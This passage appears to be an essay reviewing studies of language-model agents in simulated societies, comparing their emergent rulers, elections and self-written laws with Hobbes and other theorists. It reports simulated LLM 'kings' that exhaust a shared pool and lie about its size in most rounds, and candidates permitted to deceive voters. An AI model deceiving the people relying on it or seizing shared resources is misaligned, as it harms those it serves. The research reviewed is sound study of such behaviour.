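A small difference in one agent's behaviour can grow when agents react to one another. Ye and colleagues measured this by also having the model play against four fixed programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. They averaged the size of the effect of persona format over the four opponents and subtracted it from the effect in games between two copies of the model:

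A = (effect between two copies) − (average effect against fixed programs).

If A is positive, interaction has amplified the difference. For GPT-5.2, switching the persona from prose to a list changed cooperation by 27.1 points against the fixed programs and by 75.2 points against a copy of itself, so A is 48.1 points. Amplification was about as strong for Claude Haiku 4.5 and weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For DeepSeek, the effect shrank from 10.1 points against the fixed programs to 1.3 points against a copy of itself.

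In a game like this, memory might amplify small early differences between agents. If one agent defects early, its partner reads that defection in the history and has a reason to defect in the next round. Two agents that are slightly more suspicious than usual can then end up defecting for the rest of the game, while two that start by cooperating give each other no reason to stop.

But playing against a copy of the same model can also shrink a difference between prompts. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 58.9 percentage points between the prose and table personas against the fixed programs, but by only 1.2 against its copy. In an earlier version of the experiment, the table persona earned 2 points more per round than the prose persona against the program that always cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and mutual cooperation earns 3, so the table persona must have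 defected in practically every round while the prose persona cooperated. Yet two table personas cooperated with each other almost all the time. The list persona produced the most hostile pair, although testing the agents one at a time would have suggested the table persona.

In *Artificial Leviathan*, a small difference between runs can grow in several ways. A successful robbery goes into the robber's log, and the prompt encourages the robber to repeat what worked. A victim that loses its food falls under the rule that hungry agents rob. So wording that made agents slightly more inclined to rob on the first day could make the following weeks much more violent. But because concessions are permanent, almost any such path leads to the same end, so a stable outcome doesn't show that the path to it is stable.

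In Ye and colleagues' second simulation, 100 agents post, repost and reply to one another on a social network. When the researchers rewrote the agents' profiles from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1%. Rewording a Leviathan prompt could likewise change whom the agents rob while leaving the shares of robbery, farming and trade almost unchanged. Dai and colleagues' measures would miss this change, but it would affect how soon a ruler emerges, because an agent is supposed to concede only after repeated losses to the same robber.

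### Stronger claims need wider audits

Researchers can't test every possible wording, so they must decide how much testing is enough. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that the amount should depend on the claim. If researchers use a simulation to suggest a hypothesis, they should at least check that the result does not come from a single prompt, model or random seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws). If they claim to have found the mechanism behind an outcome, they should also vary the agents' descriptions, their memory and the rules of interaction. Claims that could guide policy need the most testing, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions.

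Ye and colleagues also distinguish changes that mean something in the society under study from changes that should not matter. Memory is a real feature of human societies, so the effect of memory depth limits the scope of the Leviathan result without discrediting it. The result can be stated as a conditional one, that these agents come under one ruler when they remember about three weeks of events. If writing the traits as a list changed the outcome, that would be a fact about the implementation. Some wording is harder to classify. The statement that glory matters more than survival could be part of the theory under test or an arbitrary choice of words, and the researchers have to decide which before they see the results.

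*Artificial Leviathan* supports the claim that GPT-3.5 Turbo agents with this prompt and these rules can produce a single ruler, and that robbery then falls. Establishing that agents submit because they want security would require tests with other prompts, other models and concessions that agents can take back.

Ye and colleagues consider the objection that such audits cost too much, especially for small laboratories. They reply that researchers can test the choices most likely to affect their claim and report which ones they left untested. For the Leviathan experiment, researchers would first test the instructions about surrender and robbery, and leave the layout of the log for later.

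### A test with neutral prompts and revocable concessions

The most useful experiment would vary both the prompt and whether concessions are permanent. Half of the societies would have the original prompt and half a neutral one. Within each half, concessions would be permanent in some societies, while in the others a subordinate could revoke them at the start of any day.

The neutral prompt would state the rules, the agent's holdings and its need to eat. It would leave out the selfish character, the distrust and the advice on when to concede. It would also state the full terms of concession, so that an agent had them when deciding whether to concede.

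In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether competing agents would cooperate without anyone suggesting it. They therefore avoided instructions such as "you may cooperate" and revealing terms such as "price war". In one of their games, 24 GPT-4 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won a dollar. Tied winners each got a dollar, so all the agents could win by choosing the same number. Under the neutral prompt, their choices gradually moved closer together as they talked. When the prompt told them to cooperate, they all chose the same number after one round of discussion, and when it described them as uncooperative, their choices stayed much further apart. Comparing the neutral result with these two makes it easier to interpret. A Leviathan experiment could likewise compare neutral agents with the original greedy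 ones and with a group described as peaceful.

Thirty runs per condition, the number Ye and colleagues used, would be a reasonable minimum. At 95% confidence, the true convergence rate could still be as low as 47% if four out of four runs converge, but is at least 90% if 30 out of 30 do. Testing four conditions on three models would take 360 runs. The same program should also run agents that toss a coin and agents that concede after a fixed number of defeats, to show what the language model adds.

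When agents can revoke concessions, the date of convergence is no longer a good measure, because a society can come under one ruler on day 20 and fall apart on day 22. A better measure would be the share of days it spends under one ruler over a fixed period, such as days 50 to 100. If neutral agents with revocable concessions spent most of that period under one ruler, and the coin-tossing agents did not, neither the original prompt nor the permanence rule could explain the result. If only the agents with the original prompt did so, the prompt would be the cause.

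Neutral agents might also just farm. They start with enough land to grow five times what they eat, and without the talk of glory they would have little reason to rob anyone. The experimenter would then have to make food scarce before the question of a ruler could come up. Starting each agent with 2 units of land instead of 10 would make an average day's farming replace only the food the agent eats that day.

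## How closely the path follows Hobbes

The agents' path most resembles what Hobbes called a commonwealth by acquisition, in which defeated people submit to their conqueror. It has little in common with the covenant of everyone with everyone, for which *Leviathan* is better known. The agents also submit for different reasons than Hobbes's subjects do, and their ruler does less for them.

### Rank, strength and distrust

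Dai and colleagues say the simulation directly represents competition for scarce food and land, the possibility of violence, and the growth of authority through explicit agreements to obey. Food was not really scarce, since nine farmers on their original land would grow about five times what they eat. But Hobbes's argument doesn't require hunger. In *Leviathan. The Second Part*, he explains that people can't live together like bees partly because man's joy "consisteth in comparing himself with other men". Social position in the experiment is a ranking, so one agent can rise only if another falls. Agents that care about rank therefore have a Hobbesian reason to fight even when food is plentiful.

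The agents' near-equal strength also matches Hobbes's account, including a detail that Dai and colleagues do not mention. In chapter 14, Hobbes writes that in the state of nature "the inequality of power is not discerned, but by the event of battle". The agents too can learn about one another's strength only by fighting, and they learn slowly. In a typical pair, an agent that has won three fights in a row still has a 30% chance of being the weaker one.

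The agents' path follows Hobbes less closely in two other respects. The agents can't band together against a strong neighbour, as the weak can in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, and their distrust comes from the prompt.

### Glory and the fear of death

The prompt ranks glory above self-preservation, which seems to reverse the order in *Leviathan*. Hobbes lists fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace. In chapter 14, he finds only two motives that could make people keep their promises, fear of the consequences of breaking them and pride in not needing to break them. He thinks such pride is too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure, who are most of mankind, and he concludes that "the passion to be reckoned upon is fear."

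The prompt's line about slander is closer to Hobbes than it seems, though. In *De Cive*, an earlier book on politics, Hobbes writes that most men "would rather lose their lives" than suffer reproach, and the agents read almost the same thing about themselves. Hobbes, however, concludes that because contempt provokes so many fights, there is a law of nature against showing hatred or scorn, whether by deeds, words, expression or laughter. Although pride is part of his explanation for fighting, he needs fear to explain why people stop.

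The agents have very little to fear. When they lose a fight, they lose goods and rank, but never their lives. They are told that they need 1 unit of food to survive, but the paper describes no agent starving. When another agent robs them, the prompt tells them to decide whether to resist based on their desire for glory and their chance of winning, and it does not mention death. In chapter 20 of Leviathan, the defeated man submits "to avoid the present stroke of death", whereas an agent that concedes after several lost fights is only avoiding further losses of goods and rank.

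An experimenter could add the missing fear of death by making some defeats fatal. At the pooled rate before convergence, an agent loses about 0.31 fights a day. If one defeat in ten killed the loser, almost half of the agents would die within three weeks. Agents that feared death should then concede much sooner. If the agents kept resisting, the model would be following the prompt's ranking of glory over life, and fear of death, the motive Hobbes relied on, would have little to do with how they came to have a ruler.

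### Submission to a victor

Hobbes says in chapter 20 that people who found a commonwealth by acquisition may submit "singly, or many together". The agents submit singly. They make eight agreements, each between a robber and its victim, and the subordinates promise one another nothing. If nine people instead instituted a sovereign by covenant, each of the eight subjects would make an agreement with each of the others, 28 in all, and none with the sovereign.

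Several rules match Hobbes's text closely. In chapter 20, the master of a servant is also master of the servant's goods, labour, children and own servants. A superior in the experiment can likewise take any amount of a subordinate's land and food. It also acquires any followers the subordinate had, just as in chapter 21 the subjects of a defeated monarch owe obedience to the conqueror he submits to. A subordinate can't submit to a second robber, which matches the rule in chapter 14 that an earlier covenant makes a later one void.

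Under the rule about inherited followers, an agent can come to rule everyone even though only one other agent ever conceded to it. Suppose agent 2 gathers seven subordinates and then concedes to agent 9, which has none. Agent 9 now rules all eight. Dai and colleagues describe convergence as the point where all agents authorise a single sovereign, but here seven of the eight subjects had no say in the choice. Hobbes would accept the result, because their previous ruler submitted to agent 9.

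For Hobbes, subjects who authorise a sovereign own his actions as if they had done them themselves, which goes beyond giving in to him. He concludes that they can never accuse the sovereign of injury, since nobody can injure himself. He requires authorisation in a commonwealth by acquisition as well as in one by institution.

No one asks the agents to accept a superior's actions as their own. A robbed agent answers with one word, and if it concedes, it then reads that it must accept its superior's actions and may not refuse. It could obey and still regard the superior as a thief. One way to test this would be to ask subordinates whether their superior wrongs them when it takes their food, and to ask independent agents the same about their robbers. If both groups gave the same answers, conceding would have led agents to tolerate the robberies but not to regard them as their own actions.

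It is also doubtful that a subordinate counts as a subject. Hobbes's servant could run away or attack his master, but has promised not to. A subordinate has no chance to resist when its superior robs it, so its obedience is closer to that of Hobbes's captive in chains, who has no obligation to his captor.

### A ruler without a sword

Dai and colleagues describe concession as an exchange of obedience for protection, but subordinates face few dangers that a superior could protect them from. The prompt does not let outsiders rob them, and nobody can cheat in a trade. The remaining danger is robbery by fellow subordinates, which the measured violence suggests was possible.

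A superior has no punishment on its list of actions, so it could respond only by robbing the offender, which would work like a fine. Dai and colleagues report no such case. Anyone with the logs could look for one by checking whether rulers rob subordinates who have just robbed someone more often than they rob other subordinates.

So the superior's acts of protection probably had little effect, but subordinates did become safer. Before convergence, the average agent gave in to 0.079 robberies a day and resisted 0.312. If it lost half of the resulting fights, it lost goods about 0.235 times a day, or once every four days. Under one ruler, the same calculation gives 0.032 times a day, or about once a month. Subordinates got the security that Hobbes promises, mostly because other agents had stopped robbing and the ruler seldom used its right to take what it liked.

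In the experiment, robbery nearly disappears under a ruler that has no coercive power, which fits poorly with a Hobbesian interpretation. Hobbes writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and too weak to make anyone secure.

Hobbes's sovereign keeps the peace through terror, and a threat that everyone believes may never have to be carried out. This partly fits the agents, who read that their superior will punish wrongdoers. But people who saw one robber after another go unpunished would eventually stop believing the threat, whereas the agents read it again before every decision, whatever has happened in the meantime. An experimenter could separate the threat from the power behind it by giving only some rulers a real power to punish, mentioning punishment in only some of the prompts, and testing all four combinations. If robbery depended only on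 whether the prompt mentioned punishment, the threat would be restraining the agents without the force that Hobbes thought it needed.

The ruler also lacks most of the sovereign's other functions. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, the sovereign makes the rules of property, judges disputes, decides on war and peace, appoints officials, and awards honours. The ruler here can only take things, and the program does much of the rest. It records who owns each unit of land from the first day, although Hobbes holds that there is no property before there is a sovereign. It also completes every trade and enforces every subordinate's concession. The agents therefore never lived entirely without a common power, and the program is closer to Hobbes's sovereign than their ruler is.

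Hobbes gives another test for a commonwealth in chapter 20. A large family with servants is a little monarchy, but it is "not properly a commonwealth" unless it is strong enough that nobody can subdue it without risking war. An agent with seven subordinates still fights alone, so an outsider can take over all eight by wearing down the ruler. By this test, the groups that form before convergence are families rather than commonwealths. The final group has no outsiders, but an experimenter could add a tenth agent after convergence and see how long the ruler stays in power.

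### When obedience ends

A permanent concession can be consistent with Hobbes. In chapter 18, subjects may not get rid of their monarch or transfer their obedience to someone else without his permission. But in chapter 21, Hobbes says that their obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them, and he describes several situations that end or limit it.

| Situation | Hobbes's subject | Subordinate in the experiment |
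|---|---|---|
| The ruler tries to kill the subject | May resist | Does not arise |
| The ruler orders the subject to go without food | May disobey | Cannot refuse when the ruler takes all its food |
| The ruler can no longer protect the subject | Owes nothing | Remains subordinate |
| An enemy captures the subject and offers life and liberty in return for obedience | May accept and become the enemy's subject | Cannot submit to anyone new |
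| The ruler submits to a conqueror | Becomes the conqueror's subject | Becomes the conqueror's subordinate |
| The ruler gives up power for himself and his heirs | Returns to the liberty of nature | Does not arise, because a superior cannot release anyone |

These exceptions follow from Hobbes's reason for having a sovereign. People give up rights to stay alive, so he thinks nobody can be understood to have given up the right to resist a killer. In chapter 14, he says that any covenant not to defend oneself against force is void.

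Hobbes's exceptions don't let a subject leave at will, for example because he dislikes the ruler or has found a better one. A program closer to the text would free a subordinate if its superior had repeatedly failed to respond when outsiders robbed the subordinate. It would also let a subordinate keep the 1 unit of food it needs for the day.

For the first of these changes to matter, outsiders would have to be able to rob subordinates. A superior would then have trouble keeping its side of the bargain. Suppose it has k subordinates, leaving 8 − k agents outside the group, and each outsider robs a random target on 62% of its turns, the earlier estimate for independent agents. The subordinates would together suffer

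0.62 × k × (8 − k) / 8

robberies a day. This is about 0.5 with one subordinate, rises to 1.2 with four, and falls back to 0.5 with seven. The superior has one action a day with which to respond. Groups would be most likely to break up when about half of the society had joined, and a ruler that got past that point would find its position increasingly secure. This would be a more Hobbesian route to a single ruler than the actual experiment, because the ruler would have to earn obedience by protecting people.

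### The "structurally Hobbesian" claim and Arnold's warnings

Dai and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They claim only a "structurally Hobbesian dynamic" and say they left out much of Hobbes's psychology, so it would be unfair to fault the experiment for that omission. The agents did follow the sequence the paper describes, starting out independent and in conflict, then making agreements to obey, and ending with a single ruler and less robbery.

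But punishment and the limits of obedience are part of the structure of Hobbes's theory, not only its psychology. The claim is accurate if it refers to a commonwealth by acquisition in which the ruler can't punish and the subjects can't leave.

*Rulers and Social Contracts among Language-Model Agents in a Hobbesian State of Nature* also responds to the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who doubts that most social simulations teach us anything about society. In *What's wrong with social simulations?* (2014), Arnold cites a survey of 279 agent-based studies, 65% of which had not fully checked their models against reality. His example of a useful model is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, in which households move when too few of their neighbours are of their own colour. Segregated areas emerge even if everyone would be content in a mixed one. The result holds under many changes to the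 model, and researchers can find out how real residents choose where to live. Later research suggested that residents react more to the changes they expect in a neighbourhood than to its current mix, which contradicts Schelling's assumption. Arnold still considers the model useful because researchers could test that assumption.

His example of failure is Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is separate from the tribute model. Small changes to the game overturn the work's conclusions, and the game's payoffs are nearly impossible to measure in real life. In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski applied the game to sticklebacks that swim up to inspect a predator in pairs. Ten years later, he and a co-author no longer used it and left open whether the fish were cooperating at all.

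Arnold warns of four dangers in modelling:

1. Modellers may neglect causes that are hard to describe formally.
2. They may have to make arbitrary choices about things they understand only vaguely, which creates false precision.
3. An untested model may give them a deceptive feeling of understanding.
4. The method may determine which questions they ask, at the expense of more important ones.

Dai and colleagues summarise this list correctly early in their paper, but they reply to a somewhat different one: oversimplification, overinterpretation, unvalidated assumptions and lack of transparency.

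Their reply on overinterpretation is the most convincing. They call the simulation a thought experiment and say it shows that a pattern of social contract formation can arise from the drives and constraints they wrote into it. They do not suggest that the agents want or believe things as people do. The paper's conclusion is less careful. It argues that social contract theory is based on human behaviour, so the similarity between the theory and the agents' behaviour indicates that language models have potential for simulating societies.

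They respond to the concern about oversimplification by pointing to the agents' traits and memory and to the runs in which they varied them. They say that they took their main assumptions from evolutionary game theory, evolutionary psychology and Hobbes, and that they regard the results as exploratory. Those theories may justify making agents covetous, but they can't justify a covetousness scale from 1.1 to 1.6, which is the false precision that Arnold describes.

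He doesn't list transparency among his four dangers, but he does complain that only 15.8% of the surveyed articles included information on where to get the model or how to replicate it. Dai and colleagues do well here because they print their main prompts, although they withhold the link to the code.

They have no direct reply to the fourth danger, and Arnold would probably insist on it. He expects modellers who took testing seriously would mostly avoid classical social contract philosophy. In an earlier conference paper, he criticised the philosopher Brian Skyrms's simulations of the social contract for leading researchers away from the problems they set out to solve.

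Arnold wants a thought experiment to help answer an empirical question that we could not have answered without it, though it need not match any real society. The Leviathan simulation might meet this standard if it led researchers to test whether people also keep the peace under a ruler who threatens but never punishes.

Hobbes would agree that no simulation could settle whether people ought to accept an absolute ruler. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, he considers the objection that no subjects have ever acknowledged so much power in a ruler. He answers that even if people everywhere built their houses on sand, it would not follow that they should. He thought founding a state depends on rules, as geometry does, and not on practice alone, as tennis does. Even if a thousand runs converged on the same outcome, they would support at most his claims about how people behave.

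### Rival descriptions of the same events

The philosopher Robert Nozick described another path to a single power in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People in a state of nature help one another against attackers, then pay specialised agencies to protect them. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies fight or agree on a judge. Clients leave agencies that lose, and one agency or federation comes to dominate each area. It then stops outsiders from using risky methods to enforce their rights against its clients, and protects the outsiders in compensation. The result is close to a state, though nobody set out to create one.

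The experiment resembles Nozick's account in that no agent aims at a single ruler for everyone, yet groups merge until only one is left. But Nozick's clients choose their protector and can switch to another, while the agents can submit only to whoever is robbing them at that moment.

An experimenter could test whether Hobbes or Nozick better describes the agents by letting them offer any other agent a share of their harvest in exchange for protection, and letting them end the arrangement. Nozick's account would fit if most agents chose a protector that had never robbed them and switched when another offered better terms, whereas a Hobbesian subject would stay with any ruler who still protected him.

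The path could be described more simply as conquest. In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume argued that almost all governments began in usurpation or conquest, without the fair consent of the people. Hobbes agreed that conquest was common but insisted that the right to rule comes from the loser's promise. The experiment's rules match Hobbes's view on this point, since an agent that loses ten fights without conceding remains independent.

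An experiment could test whether the promise itself affects behaviour. It would let all subordinates resist their superiors, and compare agents that chose to concede after three defeats with agents that the program automatically made subordinate after three defeats. Both groups would read the same rules. If the agents that chose to concede resisted less, the promise would have some effect of its own. If both groups resisted whenever they thought they could win, conquest would be the better description.

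The last alternative is that peace needs no ruler. In *Is Leviathan Required for a Peaceful Order?*, the economist de Jasay disputes Hobbes's claim that two people who want the same thing become enemies. He argues that they may trade instead, and that whether they fight depends on how much each values the thing and on what attack and defence would cost. He points to long-distance trade between Venice and Egypt, and between Scandinavia and the Black Sea, which had little or no law to protect it.

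The experiment's numbers support him on food. On the first day, a target has at most 2 units of food to steal, so a robber with even odds of success can expect to gain at most 1 unit, while a day's farming yields 5 on average. Stealing one unit of land is hardly better. At even odds, it adds an expected quarter of a unit of food to an average harvest, so the robber needs 20 days of farming to make up for the day it missed. Taking more land at once would make up the loss sooner.

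De Jasay also thinks that much of Hobbes's theory depends on the fear that invaders will arrive with united forces. The agents fought even though they can't unite. Their prompt instead emphasized glory, and de Jasay's remedy works less well against that motive, because two agents can both gain by exchanging land for food but can't both move up in a ranking.

To test his objection, an experimenter could remove the option to concede and run the society for several months. If robbery declined as the agents learned how it harmed them, they would not have needed a ruler to make peace. The closest existing evidence comes from the runs with a top-p of 0.5, in which nobody conceded and the robbing never stopped. This evidence supports Hobbes, at least for agents that care more about glory than food.

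## Rulers who are elected or imposed, and laws the agents write

In three experiments from 2026, researchers gave groups of language-model agents a ruler, an election or a legislature from the first day and compared them with groups that had none. In *Artificial Leviathan*, it is hard to tell how much the experiment's rules caused a ruler to emerge. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers imposed the institution openly and measured only its effects.

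In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes admits that people may imagine many bad consequences of unlimited power, but replies that lacking such a power leads to perpetual war among neighbours, which is much worse. By this argument, even a bad sovereign is better than none. These experiments let us examine that claim. Some rulers left their groups much better off, and others ruined them in the first month.

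### The shared-stock game

All three experiments use a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that collapses if overused. They build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In the version by Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, eight fishermen share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3:

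next month's stock = min(100, growth factor × (stock − total catch)).

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery has collapsed and the run ends.

Suppose the growth factor is always 2. If the eight fishermen catch 5 tons each, 60 tons remain and the lake refills completely. If they catch 10 tons each, only 20 tons remain. Those grow to 40, and a catch of 5 tons each the next month empties the lake. A full lake can replace a catch of up to 50 tons, or 6.25 tons each.

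Each fisherman still has a reason to take more, because he keeps all of any extra ton he catches. Once the group is catching more than the lake can replace, the group loses two tons next month for each extra ton caught, but his equal share of that loss is only a quarter of a ton.

The game resembles Hobbes's problem in that restraint benefits an agent only if the others show it too. But the agents can't rob or kill each other. A group without a ruler has only a shared lake to manage, which is a much milder condition than war, so none of these experiments can show that a bad ruler is worse than the state of nature Hobbes described.

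### Leaders with a policy and no force

In AgentElect, a simulation by Faulkner and colleagues, some groups have no leader, some have one fixed leader, and some hold an election every month. The ordinary fishermen are described neutrally, while each leader or candidate is described as altruistic (putting others' income ahead of its own), prosocial (wanting everybody to do well), individualistic (caring only about itself), or competitive (wanting to beat the rest).

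In a group of eight with elections, four agents are candidates and four are voters. The candidates publish their policies, including fishing quotas, and whoever gets the most votes leads for the month. After the catch, only the leader sees how much each agent took. The leader reports the amounts to the group, truthfully or not, and the group then holds a discussion.

The researchers ran 640 simulations of up to six months on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that, compared with having no leader, elected leadership raised welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. The figures below are for groups of eight whose prompts encouraged honesty. Each cell gives the total catch in tons, with the months survived in brackets.

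| Leadership | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 (1.9) | 153 (3.5) | 114 (5.9) |
| Elected | 179 (4.5) | 178 (5.4) | 213 (5.7) |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 (5.8) | 173 (6.0) | 224 (6.0) |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 (5.2) | 178 (5.5) | 213 (6.0) |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 (3.2) | 153 (3.0) | 222 (5.5) |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 (1.1) | 100 (1.0) | 100 (1.0) |

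Elections helped GPT-4o and Gemini groups in different ways. GPT-4o groups without a leader usually destroyed the fishery within two months, and elections more than doubled how long it lasted. Gemini groups without a leader kept their fishery going but caught very little. With elections, they caught nearly twice as much over about the same time.

The two headline percentages are hard to reproduce from the paper's tables. The tables cover eight combinations of model, group size and honesty setting, all with the same number of runs, so averaging over them should give the overall means. Those means are 172 tons with elections and 120 without, a gain of 43%, and survival of 4.7 months with elections and 3.0 without, a gain of 58%. Averaging the eight percentage gains in survival instead gives 122%, which is closer to the reported figure, but much of that comes from GPT-4.1 in honest groups of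 20, where survival rose from 1.0 month to 5.6. In three of the eight combinations, survival barely changed or fell slightly. Elections clearly helped overall, though probably by less than the reported percentages.

Elected leaders also beat fixed ones, by 16.7% in welfare. This result depends on how many of the fixed leaders were bad, and a quarter of them were competitive. Without the competitive ones, the GPT-4o groups in the table average 189 tons under a fixed leader, more than the 179 with elections. Gemini groups also do better under fixed leaders when the competitive ones are left out. The best fixed leader usually did better than elected leaders, and elections mainly protected the group from getting the worst one.

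In groups with one candidate of each type, the prosocial and altruistic candidates dominated the vote, and competitive ones often got no votes. The voters had an easy task because the selfish candidates stated their aims openly, at least in the sample policies the paper prints. One individualistic candidate says it will "create divisions among the other fishermen", and even a competitive candidate with permission to deceive opens by promising to maximise its own gain. Voters would probably find it harder to identify a selfish candidate who talked like an altruist.

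Elections also helped only when the choice of candidates was decent. When two of the four candidates were individualistic, one was competitive, and deception was allowed, GPT-4o groups lasted 1.8 months, about as long as they did without a leader.

A leader in AgentElect cannot enforce policies. The policies include many fines and suspensions, but the program does not carry them out, and each agent still chooses its own catch. Agreement alone was often enough, despite Hobbes's warning that covenants without the sword are only words. In one run, eight fishermen agreed to catch 5 tons each, and the lake still held 76 tons of fish at the start of the sixth month.

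The order of events may be part of the explanation. Groups with leaders read a policy before the first catch, while leaderless groups don't talk until after it. A catch of 5 tons each is sensible for eight fishermen, but with 20 it empties the lake immediately. All the leaderless groups of 20 collapsed in the first month. They may have needed an agreed catch size more than a leader. Letting leaderless groups talk before the first catch would test this.

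In the last row of the table, groups with a fixed competitive leader did worse than leaderless groups with every model. The same happened when the agents had permission to deceive. This is only weak evidence against Hobbes's claim. The leader did much of the harm through its own fishing, taking an average of 35 of the lake's 100 tons in GPT-4o groups and 65 in Gemini groups. A competitive agent that held no office might have done the same, and the experiment has no leaderless group with such a member, so the result shows more about the harm one greedy agent can do than about the effect of leadership. The agents were also free to ignore the leader, so Hobbes would not have called it a sovereign.

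### A king who takes what is left

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gives the ruler real power over the stock. The simulation, SovSim, adapts a laboratory experiment with people. Four agents share a pool worth $120 for 12 rounds. Each takes a multiple of $3, up to $30. What remains doubles, up to $120 again, unless it is below $12, in which case the pool has collapsed. Unlike the fishermen, the agents also earn something from what they leave behind. In each round,

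payoff = amount taken / 3 + pool left after everyone has taken / 4.

In the equal version, all four agents are citizens and choose at the same time. In the others, three workers or peasants choose first, and a ruler chooses after seeing what they took. The ruler is either a boss, who has the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a king, who may take everything left.

In a typical round of the GPT-4o runs, three peasants take $12 each from the $120 pool and the king takes $15, which leaves $69. The king earns 15/3 + 69/4 = $22.25, and each peasant earns 12/3 + 69/4 = $21.25. The remaining $69 would double to $138, but the pool is capped at $120, so it returns to $120.

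If the king took all $84, it would earn $28 and each peasant $4, and the pool would be gone. The king would gain $5.75 at once but lose everything it would have earned later. If it repeated the typical round eleven times and took $75 in the last round, it would earn about $272 in total.

Borah ran each version five times per model. The table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

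| Model | No ruler | Boss | King | King who may lie about the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Survival fell by an average of 76.7% per model under a king. In total, 27 of 30 pools survived without a ruler and 7 of 30 survived with a king. Five further models all preserved the pool without a ruler, but only Gemini-3.1-Flash preserved it in every run under a king. In those runs, the peasants took more than an equal sustainable share in every round, and the king preserved the pool by taking less.

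Comparing a boss with a king is cleaner than comparing either with no ruler, because the two differ in little besides the limit on how much a boss can take. With GPT-5, the pool always survived under a boss, but under a king it always collapsed, after 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-5's bosses took more than an equal sustainable share in every round, but the limit kept them from taking enough to exhaust the pool.

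In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives a reason to trust a monarch with unlimited power. He says the monarch's private interest is the same as the public's, because no king can be rich if his subjects are poor. SovSim's payoffs align the two interests until the last round, and a king that preserves the pool earns nearly ten times as much as one that seizes it on the first day. Despite this incentive, no king preserved the pool in seven of the eleven models.

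Bad arithmetic alone does not explain why the kings failed to act on it. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions. As king, it took 96% of what the peasants left and usually ended the game in the first round. In one trace, it found $78 remaining, decided to maximise its payoff and took $72, which earned it $6 more that month than taking nothing would have.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It includes the formula for "this month" and gives the king a sovereign right to any amount, but the printed instructions do not mention the collapse threshold or a goal of reaching the highest total over 12 rounds. The royal vocabulary seems to matter less, since every pool still survived under GPT-4o and collapsed under GPT-4o-mini when Borah renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A".

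GPT-4o's restraint was also partly calculated. Its kings took around $15 a round until the twelfth, then around $75 in that round, explaining that in the final month there was no need to think about regeneration. This fits Olson's account of the stationary bandit, who should take more when he learns that his rule is about to end.

Kings who could lie did so in 94% of rounds. Most understated the size of the pool so that the peasants would take less and leave more for the king. Lying made the payoffs more unequal but had no statistically detectable effect on how long the pool lasted, perhaps because most kings were already destroying it without lying.

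SovSim is a limited test of Hobbes because it covers only the harms of having a ruler. The king protects nobody, settles no disputes and makes no rules. Peasants can't attack one another, and citizens without a ruler already preserved the pool in 27 of 30 runs, so a good king could improve very little. The results show that agents who can manage without a ruler may lose everything when they get one. SovSim does not test Hobbes's claim that people could not manage without a ruler.

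### Laws that the agents write

Hobbes allows the sovereign to be an assembly, and the agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) come close to being one. Their laws bind everyone, including themselves. In the simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings is permanently eliminated.

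After each catch, the agents discuss what to do and may propose laws, which they write as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. The software first runs each proposal on a copy of the world. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round until the agents repeal it.

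Rehm compared these communities with others that could talk but not legislate, using eight models and five runs of each. When fish were plentiful, 30 of the 40 communities that could legislate reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 21 of the 40 that could not. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons.

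In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can replace only 28 units a round, enough to feed four of the five agents. Without savings, someone has to leave or starve. Only one of the 40 communities with laws avoided starvation, and none of the 40 without laws did.

The agents recognized the solution and often proposed it. Across all versions of the lake, 366 of their 2,171 proposals would have removed a member named on the ballot. Only six of these (1.6%) passed, compared with 35% of catch limits. In the harshest version, agents voted for laws that would remove them 6% of the time. Hobbes would expect this, since he thinks nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. The low support among agents the law would have spared, who voted for it only 18% of the time, is harder to explain in his terms.

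The vote depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm had all eight models vote on different versions of a law from one of the runs. When the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour. The share rose to 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the list of effects showed nobody leaving. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

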